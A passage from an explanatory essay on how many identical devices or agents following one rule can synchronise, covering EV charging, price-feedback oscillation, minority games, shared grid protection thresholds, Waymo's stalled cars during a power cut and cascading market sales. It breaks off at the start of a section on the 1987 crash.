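Lee and Zhang (2022) examined this in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, using data that ecobee thermostat owners had agreed to share. According to Utility Dive, which quotes the paper, these homes' average daily morning peak in heating demand was 40% higher than earlier estimates, which had not accounted for homes reheating after thermostats automatically lowered the temperature overnight. The comparison uses different data sets rather than the same homes before and after they installed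 the thermostat, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who buy one and share its data.

Zhang told Utility Dive that it is easy to keep heat pumps from starting at exactly the same moment, and those in Cornell University's graduate housing already start after a randomized delay. He was more concerned about the total energy that homes need on a winter morning, when solar panels produce little and fossil-fuel plants make up the shortfall. A delay of a few minutes barely changes that total. Zhang did not consider this demand a problem yet, because few homes in the region used heat pumps. New York's grid operator expects its yearly peak in demand to move from summer to winter in the mid-2030s.

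People undo some of this synchronization by changing the settings. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, identifies five scheduling patterns in nine years of ecobee thermostat data from California. It criticizes grid models for assuming idealized control and overlooking this variety.

### When natural differences spread the load

Cars also differ in when they arrive, how full their batteries are and how far they will drive the next day. Some of these differences do little to lower the peak. If the cheapest hour is 2 a.m., a car that comes home at 5 p.m. and one that comes home at 11 p.m. will both charge then. In the German village simulation, cars had individual trips and arrival times, yet the highest line load came at 00:45. Arrival times matter more when power is cheapest around noon and commuters' cars are away. In 16 of the 52 summer weeks that Hein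 and colleagues tested, the common 6 p.m. start produced a higher peak than cost minimization, and in 14 of those 16, power was usually cheapest around midday.

Different energy needs have a limited effect because every car that charges that night uses the cheapest hour. A car that needs one hour of charging uses only that hour, and a car that needs three uses the cheapest three. The table applies this to the 100,000 cars, which take 1,400 MWh per night in every row.

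| Fleet | Cheapest hour | Second | Third | Fourth to sixth | Seventh to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every car needs 14 kWh | 700 MW | 700 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal groups need 7, 14 and 21 kWh | 700 MW | 467 MW | 233 MW | 0 | 0 |
| A third of the cars charge each night, taking 42 kWh each | 233 MW | 233 MW | 233 MW | 233 MW | 0 |
| Charging spread evenly over the night | 140 MW | 140 MW | 140 MW | 140 MW | 140 MW |

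Charging on different nights lowers the peak far more than differences in drivers' needs do. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* summarizes a study by Unterluggauer and colleagues of a Danish urban network in which all home charging was delayed until midnight. When drivers did not charge every day, the total peak rose by less than 32%, about as much as with uncontrolled charging. When all cars charged daily or on the same day, it rose by 183–215%, and 108 to 178 of the network's 284 transformers exceeded their ratings.

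A controller that plans further ahead can remove this protection. If the cars in the third row of the table could compare prices over three nights and wait for the cheapest, they would all charge that night and draw 700 MW for six hours. In another Danish simulation in the same review, new peaks occurred in every run once controllers optimized over several days and charging fell on the same night. Drivers can produce a similar effect by plugging in only when power is cheap. Brockmann and colleagues modeled this with data from about 28,000 Norwegian charging sessions. For 100 cars, the coincidence factor was 20% under a flat price, 31% when controllers followed prices but drivers did not, and 54% when drivers were as price-sensitive as the model allowed.

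Differences between the devices may also be too small to matter. Hein and colleagues varied the heat pumps' power, efficiency, storage and the temperature at which heating began. The heat pumps still followed the same ranking of prices, and the winter peak fell by only 1–3%.

### Controllers that learn from the same prices

Engineers can also train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to favor those that earn a higher reward. *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) describes several such systems for homes. One shifts appliance use from peak to off-peak hours, taking residents' feedback into account, and another manages heating and hot water to use more of a home's own solar power.

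If a policy is trained on recorded prices and rewarded for lowering the bill, it will be a price-taker even though nobody wrote that assumption into it, because recorded prices don't change in response to its actions. Copies of the policy should then crowd into cheap hours, much as copies of the sorting rule do. Training a separate controller for each home would probably help little if all of them learned from the same record. Training many controllers together in a simulated network could work better, provided that their reward depended on their combined load.

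Prediction errors would also affect how widely a fleet of learned controllers spreads its charging across hours. The simulations by Hein and colleagues and by Hirth give controllers perfect knowledge of future prices, but a learned policy may have to predict them and will sometimes pick the wrong hour. Controllers that learned separately may make different mistakes, which would spread some of their load. Copies of one policy given the same price history make the same prediction, so they can all charge in the same hour even when it is not the cheapest.

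## How a delayed response to the crowd produces oscillation

Suppose the 100,000 cars can charge at either 2 a.m. or 3 a.m., and a retailer sets each night's prices from the previous night's demand. On Monday 2 a.m. is slightly cheaper, so every car charges then and the fleet draws 700 MW. The retailer raises the 2 a.m. price for Tuesday, and all the cars move to 3 a.m. On Wednesday they move back. The fleet keeps alternating even though each controller picks the cheaper hour for its owner every night. An even split would be better, with 350 MW in each hour, but no owner has a reason to start one, because an owner whose car stayed in the more expensive hour would pay more and barely change the total.

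The price does respond to the fleet here, but one night late, and the delay causes the swing.

### The loop gain

A simple model shows when such a loop settles. Take a level of demand at which the price gives the fleet no reason to change, and call it the resting point. For every unit of demand above that point, the price rises by b. For every unit of price above its resting value, demand in the next round falls by e. If demand is off by x in one round, the price is off by bx, and

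next deviation = −e × bx = −be × x.

The product be is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a population's response to a signal changes that signal in the next round. The minus sign makes the deviation change direction each round. Where the response instead pushes the signal further the same way, as when falling prices trigger more sales, the deviation grows without turning back. Each loop in the table starts 100 MW above its resting point. In the last column, only half the devices, chosen at random, update in each round.

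| Round | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 1.5, half update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | −50 | −150 | −25 |
| 2 | 25 | 225 | 6.3 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −337.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 506 | 0.4 |

The deviation changes sign each round. Its size halves at a gain of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and grows by half at 1.5. In a real fleet, the swings can't grow without limit because chargers can't draw less than zero or more than their rated power. If the 100,000 cars have a resting point of 350 MW and a gain of 1.5, a 100 MW disturbance takes them to their full 700 MW in the fourth round, and from then on they alternate between zero and 700 MW.

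Adding devices raises the gain even if nobody changes the policy. If 100 MW of extra demand raises the price by one cent, and a one-cent increase makes the fleet cut its demand by 50 MW, the gain is 0.5. Three fleets of that size would cut 150 MW for the same increase, raising the gain to 1.5. A utility that tested only the first fleet would have seen every disturbance die away.

A high gain helps steady the grid when there is no delay. If devices could respond to the price while it was forming, an outside disturbance of 100 MW would shrink to 100/(1 + be), which is 67 MW at a gain of 0.5 and 40 MW at 1.5. But the same high gain makes the fleet oscillate when its response comes a round late.

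Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter analyzed this loop in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011) for customers who pay the wholesale price as it changes. In their model, the grid operator knows what power costs to produce but not what customers would pay for it. It therefore predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the last unit needed to meet it. Customers adjust their demand to the price, which makes the prediction wrong. If the operator instead announces prices after the interval and customers assume that the last price will hold, the equations are the same, but the customers bear the cost of the error instead of the seller.

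Their condition for stability is that the customers' price elasticity stays below the producers' at every price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. The simple model has the same condition in absolute units. When the price rises by one unit, producers supply 1/b more and customers take e less, so the ratio of the customers' response to the producers' is b × e, which must stay below 1. The elasticity condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In one of their examples, the customers' elasticity reaches twice the producers' and the market still settles, because part of the demand ignores the price.

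Volatility can rise well before the market becomes unstable. Roozbehani and colleagues derived an upper limit on the volatility that random disturbances of a given size can cause. The limit grows as 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest ratio of the two elasticities, so it is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at 0.5, and fifty times as high at 0.99. Letting the operator forecast demand from a weighted average of several past intervals did little to help. No choice of weights made the market settle from every starting point once θ exceeded 1.05, although markets that started close to their resting point could settle with θ as high as about 3.

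They also simulated a day of prices updated every five minutes and added up the proportional changes from one step to the next. Real-time pricing raised that total 51-fold in one market and 2.3-fold in another. Demand from customers who ignored the price was set to only 7.5% of its original level in the first market and 70% in the second, but production costs and customers' preferences also differed, so the difference in demand alone does not explain the gap. Further runs kept the cost curve fixed and varied the share of demand that followed the price, and volatility rose with that share. The model leaves out congested lines, limits on generating capacity and unpredictable supply. The researchers acknowledge that more responsive customers may be desirable on a grid with volatile generation.

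### Slowing the response

A fleet can keep all its flexibility and still avoid the oscillation if its members don't all react in the same round. Let a random fraction a of the devices update each time, while the rest keep their previous demand. The devices that wait carry over (1 − a) of the old deviation, and those that update contribute −a × be of it, so

next deviation = [1 − a(1 + be)] × x.

With a gain of 1.5 and half the devices updating each round, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. The size of the deviation grew by half each round when all of them updated, but now it shrinks by three quarters, as the last column of the table shows.

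The loop settles as long as a is below 2/(1 + be), which is 0.8 in this case. At a = 0.4, the deviation disappears in a single round. Smaller fractions are safe but slow. At a = 0.05, the deviation takes about five rounds to halve. The safe range also shrinks as the fleet grows. At a gain of 9, updating half the devices gives a multiplier of −4, and the loop settles only if fewer than a fifth update. A designer who doesn't know the gain has to choose a small fraction and accept a slow response.

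The devices that update must also be a new random sample each round. Suppose the designer saves effort by letting devices recompute only when the price has moved by more than a penny. Few devices will update in quiet periods, but all of them will update after a large price change, which returns a to 1 in the round when the deviation is largest.

If only some customers ever see the changing price, and they account for a share s of the flexible demand, the multiplier is −s × be, which is −0.75 when s is one half and the gain is 1.5. The loop settles, though more slowly than with half the devices updating at random, and half the flexibility goes unused. Roozbehani and colleagues similarly concluded from their own equations that a small share of customers on real-time prices does little harm, and that concern should begin when a large part of the population joins.

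Ma, Callaway and Hiskens (2013), in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, slowed the response by changing what each car minimizes. Before the night begins, the utility broadcasts the demand it expects from everything except cars. Each car calculates its cheapest charging plan, given the average plan from the previous round, and sends it to the utility. The utility then broadcasts the new average, and the process is meant to repeat until no plan changes. But if each car minimizes only its charging cost, the plans swing back and forth indefinitely, because hours with heavy charging in one round become expensive and the cars avoid them in the next.

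To stop this, the researchers added a cost that grows with the square of the difference between a car's plan and the average plan. A penalty for being different might seem likely to bunch the cars together, but the average comes from the previous round, so the penalty limits how far each car moves in one step. A version with two hours and no other demand makes the effect visible. Let the average car's charging in the first hour be x above an even split. The price in each hour rises by b per unit of average charging, and the penalty is d times the squared difference in each hour. Each car's best plan then lies bx/(2d) away from the average, toward the cheaper hour, which gives

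next deviation = [1 − b/(2d)] × x.

With d = 0.2b, the multiplier is −1.5 and the plans diverge. Doubling the penalty to d = 0.4b changes the multiplier to −0.25, the same value as when only a random half of the unstable fleet updates.

Ma and colleagues tested the full method on a summer night in the American Midwest, with plug-in cars making up about 30% of the region's vehicles. With a large enough penalty, identical cars settled in a few rounds on a plan that filled the overnight dip in demand as cheaply as a central controller could have. A penalty somewhat smaller than their mathematical condition required also worked, but with a much smaller one the swings returned. Once identical cars settle on a plan, each car's plan equals the average, so the penalty is zero. Cars that need different amounts of energy always incur some penalty, which makes the result slightly worse than the cheapest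 possible plan. The failed rounds are harmless here because they take place before any car draws power. If the cars instead charged according to each round's plan on successive nights, the swings would occur on the network.

### Delay inside the devices

Delay can come from the room as well as from the price signal, because an air conditioner takes many minutes to change the temperature that determines whether it runs. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated 1,000 air conditioners under transactive control, in which devices bid for power in a small local market. Every five minutes, each unit bids a price that rises with the temperature of its room relative to the owner's chosen setting. A coordinator broadcasts a base price. If the units that accept it would together draw more than the feeder can carry, which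 the researchers set at 70% of the units' combined maximum, the coordinator raises the price until enough of them drop out. A unit runs when its thermostat calls for cooling and its bid at least matches the price.

The rooms began at varied temperatures. The base price stayed at $42 per MWh for six hours, and most units bid too little to run, so the rooms warmed and their temperatures converged within a few hours, much as they would in a power cut. When the price fell to $20, demand rose to the feeder limit and stayed there. Six hours later the price fell to $9, and total demand began to swing widely, repeatedly hitting the limit. Because the long expensive period had evened out the room temperatures, units with similar bids ran together, cooled their rooms and lowered their bids, and then other groups whose rooms had warmed up took their place.

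Nazir and Hiskens name four factors that can contribute to the oscillations:

- sharp changes in the broadcast price;
- too little diversity in the bid curves, which translate temperature into a price;
- a feeder limit so low that demand keeps reaching it;
- the shape of the bid curves.

Small price movements can switch many units at once when bids are close together. When the base price moved between $20 and $30, a slight rise shut off many units and a slight fall turned many back on. After the researchers gave subgroups similar bid curves, each subgroup synchronized separately, and total demand became a mixture of several oscillations with different frequencies.

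Giving the owners different temperature settings hardly helped. Bids depend on how far each room's temperature is from its own setting, and those gaps can synchronize even if one owner prefers 20 °C and another 23 °C. Diversity spreads the load only if it affects the quantity that determines when a device switches. In the simulations, the market kept demand within the feeder limit throughout but still produced a load that swung every few minutes. Trials in real homes have reduced peak demand with the same approach.

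### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In the simple price model, a controller could escape the delay by predicting the crowd's next move instead of reacting to its last one. If every device expected the resting price and chose its demand accordingly, that price would result and the forecast would be correct. This works because demand in that model changes gradually with price. When each agent faces an all-or-nothing choice, a forecast that everyone believes can turn out false because everyone acts on it.

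Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each Thursday, 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes only if he expects fewer than 60. This is a congestion game, in which an option becomes worse as more players choose it. If everybody accepts a forecast of 30, all 100 go, and if everybody accepts a forecast of 80, nobody goes.

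Electricity suppliers have the same problem when flexible customers avoid the hours that the day-ahead forecast made expensive. Kühnlenz and colleagues call such a forecast a "never-fulfilling prophecy". If a supplier includes the expected shift in its forecast, it only changes the prices, and customers respond to the new prices instead. Customers always respond last because the market closes before they choose when to use electricity.

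Arthur's solution for the bar was to give people different ways of forecasting. He wrote several dozen simple predictors, such as last week's attendance, the average of the last four weeks or the number from five weeks ago, and gave each of the 100 people a random handful. Each week, every person followed whichever of their own predictors had been most accurate. Average attendance always converged to 60. Weekly attendance still fluctuated, but lasting cycles disappeared because anyone who noticed that the bar filled every third week stayed home that week.

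On average, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 visitors and 60% forecast fewer. If 70% of them forecast a crowd for a long time, only about 30 people would come. That would improve the record of predictors that forecast around 30 and bring people back, restoring the balance. People kept switching between individual predictors even after the proportions had settled. Arthur found the same result with other types and numbers of predictors, as long as they covered the range of possible forecasts to some degree. *A Comparative Analysis of Different Expectation Models for the El Farol Bar*, a later simulation study, also found that varied decisions were the key factor in keeping attendance steady.

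Arthur left readers to consider the case where everyone has the same set of predictors. If they also had the same record of attendance, they would all rank the predictors identically and follow the same one. Attendance would be 0 or 100 every week, however good the predictors were. Adding more predictors to the common set would change which weeks were empty but would not bring attendance to 60.

Identical people could still do well if each chose at random, independently of the others. If everyone goes with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, so attendance would be between 50 and 70 in most weeks. Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically that attendance in Arthur's simulation comes to resemble such an equilibrium, in which players randomize and none can gain by changing their odds. This explains why attendance looks random although Arthur's simulated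 people follow fixed rules. The choices must be independent because a hundred copies that drew the same random number each Thursday would again fill the bar or leave it empty.

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to what became known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win in a round. If only ten players choose one side, only those ten win, although hundreds more could have joined them and still won. Large fluctuations in attendance therefore waste points that players could have won. If everyone tossed a private coin, about 488 players would win in an average round.

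The players learn only which side won. Each remembers the last few results and holds several strategies. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible recent history. If players remember three rounds, there are eight possible histories and 2⁸, or 256, different tables. As in Arthur's model, players use whichever of their tables would have scored best so far. Attendance fluctuated around half the population, and less so when players remembered ten rounds rather than six.

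As Challet and Zhang raised the number of tables per player from two to nine, players tended to do worse, because they switched more often to a table that had just done well and was about to fail. Players who switched often generally won less. Challet and Zhang suggest that players could partly avoid the problem by switching only after a larger difference in score, which is another way of slowing the response.

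Their experiment with copying bears most directly on fleets that run one policy. At intervals they removed the worst player and replaced it with a clone of the best. When they let one of the clone's tables change at random, the fluctuations shrank over time and the average player won more. With exact clones, copies of the best player eventually filled the population, and the game showed "tremendous waste", because the winning strategies had been good against a varied crowd that no longer existed. The clones could still choose differently, because each new one began with its scores at zero and so ranked its tables using a different stretch of history. Clones that started together with the same scores would all take the same side in every round, and nobody would win.

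## Shared thresholds: devices that all act in the same emergency

The fleets described so far respond to a signal every day or every round, so an operator can watch them move together. Copies can also share a rule that they almost never use. Many protective rules have the form "if the reading passes X, disconnect". As long as the reading stays below every threshold, a fleet with one shared threshold behaves exactly like a fleet with many different ones. If all the devices share the threshold X and the reading passes it everywhere at once, the whole fleet disconnects. Investment funds that sell at a set loss follow the same kind of rule.

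Records of calm hours understated the correlation among home batteries, but for devices that disconnect only in an emergency, such records can't be used to calculate a correlation at all. If neither of two devices has ever disconnected, the correlation r between their disconnections is undefined, and it becomes 1 once both disconnect in the first emergency.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the grid's alternating current. The inverter also measures the grid's frequency and voltage and disconnects if either leaves a permitted range. Until 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011). FNN is the German technical body that writes these connection rules.

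The rule made sense when solar power was rare. High frequency is a sign of surplus power, so switching off a few small generators helps a little. Disconnection also guards against islanding, in which local generators keep a severed part of the network live and endanger repair crews. Losing every rooftop system at once was not a concern, because together they produced very little power.

Solar power then grew rapidly because of subsidies. By the first half of 2011, it supplied more than 3.5% of Germany's electricity, according to the trade article *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011). That average includes nights and cloudy days, so the share at noon on a sunny day was much higher. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the output at risk with the capacity of 9 to 13 large power plants. The whole European grid's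 reserves could cover a loss of up to 3 GW.

Suppose 12 GW of solar power is running and Europe has a surplus of 2 GW, perhaps because a fault has cut off some consumers. The frequency rises to 50.2 Hz and all 12 GW disconnects. Europe now has a shortage of 10 GW, more than three times the reserve, and the frequency falls steeply. Each inverter responded correctly to a surplus, but together they removed six times as much power as necessary.

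The fall in frequency could then cause a second group of devices to disconnect. NS Energy reports that other small generators shared a lower threshold of 49.5 Hz, which also put the grid at risk. If they disconnected, the shortage would deepen and the frequency would fall further.

The grid sometimes came close to the upper threshold without any major fault. On 13 December 2011, the frequency rose from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz between 23:30 and 23:55, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Solar panels were producing no power at that hour, but ENTSO-E warned that a similar rise could occur in daytime, especially at a weekend, and bring the frequency near 50.2 Hz in normal operation.

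New systems followed a revised rule from 2011. In 2012, the government issued the System Stability Ordinance, which required network operators to retrofit existing systems and system owners to cooperate. Bernd Engel of the Technical University of Braunschweig told Clean Energy Wire that, under the ordinance, solar inverters reduce their output continuously when the frequency is too high.

With a gradual reduction, the fleet cuts only as much output as needed. In the example, suppose the 12 GW fleet reduces its output by 1 GW for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz. At 50.4 Hz it has removed the 2 GW surplus, and the frequency stops rising. Inverters that can only switch on or off can achieve nearly the same result if installers spread their thresholds evenly between 50.2 and 51.4 Hz. Only about a sixth of the inverters then disconnect before the surplus is gone.

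The retrofit was slow because it involved network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) describes delays in upgrading about 90,000 medium-sized systems. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt. The 2011 study had recommended this limit, and a start date of September 2005, to keep costs down. A partial retrofit can be enough, because the grid is safe once the block still sharing the old threshold is smaller than the reserve.

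### The Blue Cut fire

Engineers in Germany found the shared threshold before the frequency reached it, but in California they found one only after an incident. On the morning of 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines northeast of Los Angeles and caused repeated short circuits. At 11:45 a.m., one of them led large solar plants to cut their output by 1,178 MW, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. The short circuit had not cut off any of the plants, and equipment on the network cleared it within 42 milliseconds.

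About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that misread the frequency. They were programmed to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 Hz, well below the American standard of 60 Hz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

An inverter estimates frequency from how fast the local voltage wave advances through its cycle. At 60 Hz, the wave advances 216° in 10 milliseconds. A short circuit can shift the wave abruptly. If it sets the wave back 11° in that time, a simple measurement gives an advance of only 205°, or about 57 Hz. The inverters used a more elaborate method, but it was vulnerable to the same jump. When manufacturers replayed the recorded disturbance into their inverters, one model again indicated a frequency far below the true one.

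An ambiguous table in NERC's standard also shaped the inverter settings at plants with different owners. It listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less, which manufacturers took as an order to disconnect. NERC recommended clarifying that a generator may disconnect at those frequencies if necessary to protect equipment, but doesn't have to.

Most of the remaining loss, about 450 MW, came from a second shared setting, which made inverters pause whenever voltage dropped below 90% of normal. They then took about two minutes to return to full output. Many manufacturers had copied their default settings from a standard for generators under 10 MW on local networks, where engineers had wanted small plants to stop supplying power during a fault. As in Germany, a fleet large enough to affect the whole grid was following a rule meant for small generators.

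The inverters shared the same misreading, and it affected the grid because so many of them stopped at once. One inverter that stops for five minutes costs its owner a little revenue, but hundreds of megawatts stopping together use up the grid's reserves. In simulations, NERC found that a single fault could lower the voltage enough to pause about 7,200 MW of solar power.

The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The inverters still share the 57 Hz threshold, but a distortion that lasts a fraction of a second can no longer make them disconnect. The pauses were harder to remove. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

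Once California's operators knew what to look for, they counted eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four more elsewhere in the western grid in 2024, the largest a loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power on 25 March.

### Data centers that disconnect after three dips

Large consumers can share a protective rule too. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line led data centers to drop about 1,500 MW of load, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the Dominion zone, which covers much of Virginia.

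Data centers have batteries that take over when the grid voltage drops. Most drops last milliseconds, and many systems then return to grid power automatically. Some data centers also count the drops and, after a set number (typically three within a minute), switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. This makes sense for a single building, because repeated drops may mean that the supply is about to fail.

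After a fault, automatic equipment on the transmission line switches the line back on in case the cause has gone, as it often has after a lightning strike. Here a surge-protection device had failed permanently, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The equipment made three attempts at each end of the line, the first at both ends simultaneously, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

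Every counter had reached the same number because every building had received the same dips. This shared history had aligned their internal states in 16 seconds, much as a power cut aligns freezers over hours. Neither a single dip nor three dips spread over several minutes would have revealed the rule. An engineer would have needed to reproduce the line's reconnection sequence as well as the fault to find it in a test.

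Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for data centers, argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine, 2026) that no individual setting was wrong. He blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs from campus to campus, and the lack of coordination between those designs and the utilities' reconnection routines.

The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to lower the voltage. But on 22 July 2026, another line fault in Northern Virginia led to the loss of about 3,800 MW of load. According to PJM's preliminary account, the load disconnected in two waves. The loss of 2,970 MW in the first wave raised the network's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The data centers in the second wave had tolerated the original fault and disconnected only because of the high voltage that followed the first wave. Different thresholds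 therefore don't protect a fleet if each group's disconnection pushes the measured value past the next group's threshold.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A shared rule can also overload the people who supervise a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m., according to its regulatory filing (Waymo, 2026).

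Waymo's driving policy treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

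Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Such a backlog can form suddenly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. For example, if workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet makes 15, most cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by two thirds, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker.

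The waiting cars also made the streets harder for others to use. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis blocked others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

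Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to continue. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

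Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. The requests caused little trouble when they came from a few dozen cars, just as disconnecting at 50.2 Hz did when few roofs had solar panels.

The company has since added an alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. At a hearing described in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send these requests. This removes most of the load on the remote workers, but if Waymo marked the wrong region, every car there would rely on the same mistaken information. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the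 supervisors were skeptical about the supply of remote workers, which Jain said the company could increase with demand.

The update covers only one cause of stalled cars. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

### Why trials miss the shared branch

A test of one device can show that it follows the rule, but not what happens when a whole fleet follows it. A German inverter that disconnected at 50.2 Hz was working as required. Stricter testing would have made the problem worse, because it would have removed the faulty units that stayed connected. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, from DNV, a company that certifies energy equipment, therefore recommends testing the system as well as its components.

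A trial with many devices gives much less information about a shared trigger than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 devices run for a year. If each has an independent fault that appears about once in ten years, the trial will produce around 100 failures. If all of them share a branch whose trigger arrives at random about once in ten years, the trial has a 90% chance of producing none. Adding another 9,000 devices leaves that chance unchanged, because the same event triggers all of them. The trial would have to last 30 years to have a 95% chance of including one such event.

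In a guideline on generator behavior, VDE FNN warns that a fault in many small units may go unnoticed for a long time while the rest of the grid compensates for it. Operators could once check the control behavior of each large power station, but they can't check every small unit that replaces it.

Engineers can create the trigger instead of waiting for it to occur. The inverter manufacturers did this when they replayed the recorded fault, and the same replay before 2016 would have exposed the misreading. Engineers then have to multiply one device's response by the number of devices that share it and compare the total with what the grid can absorb. NERC wants operators to require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, so that planners can do this calculation before the loads connect.

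The test also has to match the size of the fleet. Waymo had experience with power cuts, and a review of individual crossings would have found thousands of successes, but the number of cars that might request help at the same time had changed. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans and exercises that grow with the fleet. Koopman said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

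Engineers can search an inverter's settings for thresholds and count how many units share each one. A learned policy has no list of thresholds to search, so its developers have to guess which rare conditions might make every copy change its behavior, and test each condition.

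## Crowded selling and flash crashes in financial markets

An investment fund that sells at a set loss protects itself, as an inverter does by disconnecting at 50.2 Hz. But the sale also lowers the price for everyone else who owns the same shares, and some of those owners have loss limits too. Investors willing to buy at short notice have limited money, which can absorb one fund's sales but not those of many funds selling at once.

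### How sales deepen a fall

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 4%. Some funds follow a rule that makes them sell $2 billion of shares for each 1% fall, and each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by another 0.25%. The first fall triggers $8 billion of sales, which lower prices by 2%. That second fall triggers $4 billion of sales and a further fall of 1%, and so on. Call the first fall D, and let k be the further fall that each 1% fall causes, here 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If k is below 1, the total fall is

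D + kD + k²D + … = D/(1 − k).

Each market in the table starts with a 4% fall. The sales double the first shock at k = 0.5 and multiply it by five at k = 0.8.

| k | Fall after one round of sales | After three rounds | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 7.6% | 13.8% | 40% |

The last two markets look almost the same after one round, but one will fall twice as far as the other. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

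Like the loop gain in the electricity model, k is the product of a population's response to a price and the effect of that response on the price. The electricity loop corrects itself and overshoots only because the correction arrives late. A selling rule pushes the price further in the direction it was already moving, so its loop can do damage even without a delay.

Slowing the response therefore helps less than it did with the car chargers. If only half the funds sold in each round and the rest sold later, the same sales would happen and the total would still be D/(1 − k). The extra time helps only if it allows other investors to buy.

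The value of k depends on how alike the investors are. Suppose another group of funds buys $1.2 billion of shares for each 1% fall because it considers them cheap. Net sales are then $0.8 billion, k is 0.2, and the 4% shock grows to a 5% fall. If those funds instead copied the selling rule and sold $1.2 billion for each 1% fall, net sales would be $3.2 billion, k would be 0.8, and the same shock would grow to a 20% fall.

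### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a trading rule that aimed to keep a portfolio's value above a floor by moving money out of shares as they fell.

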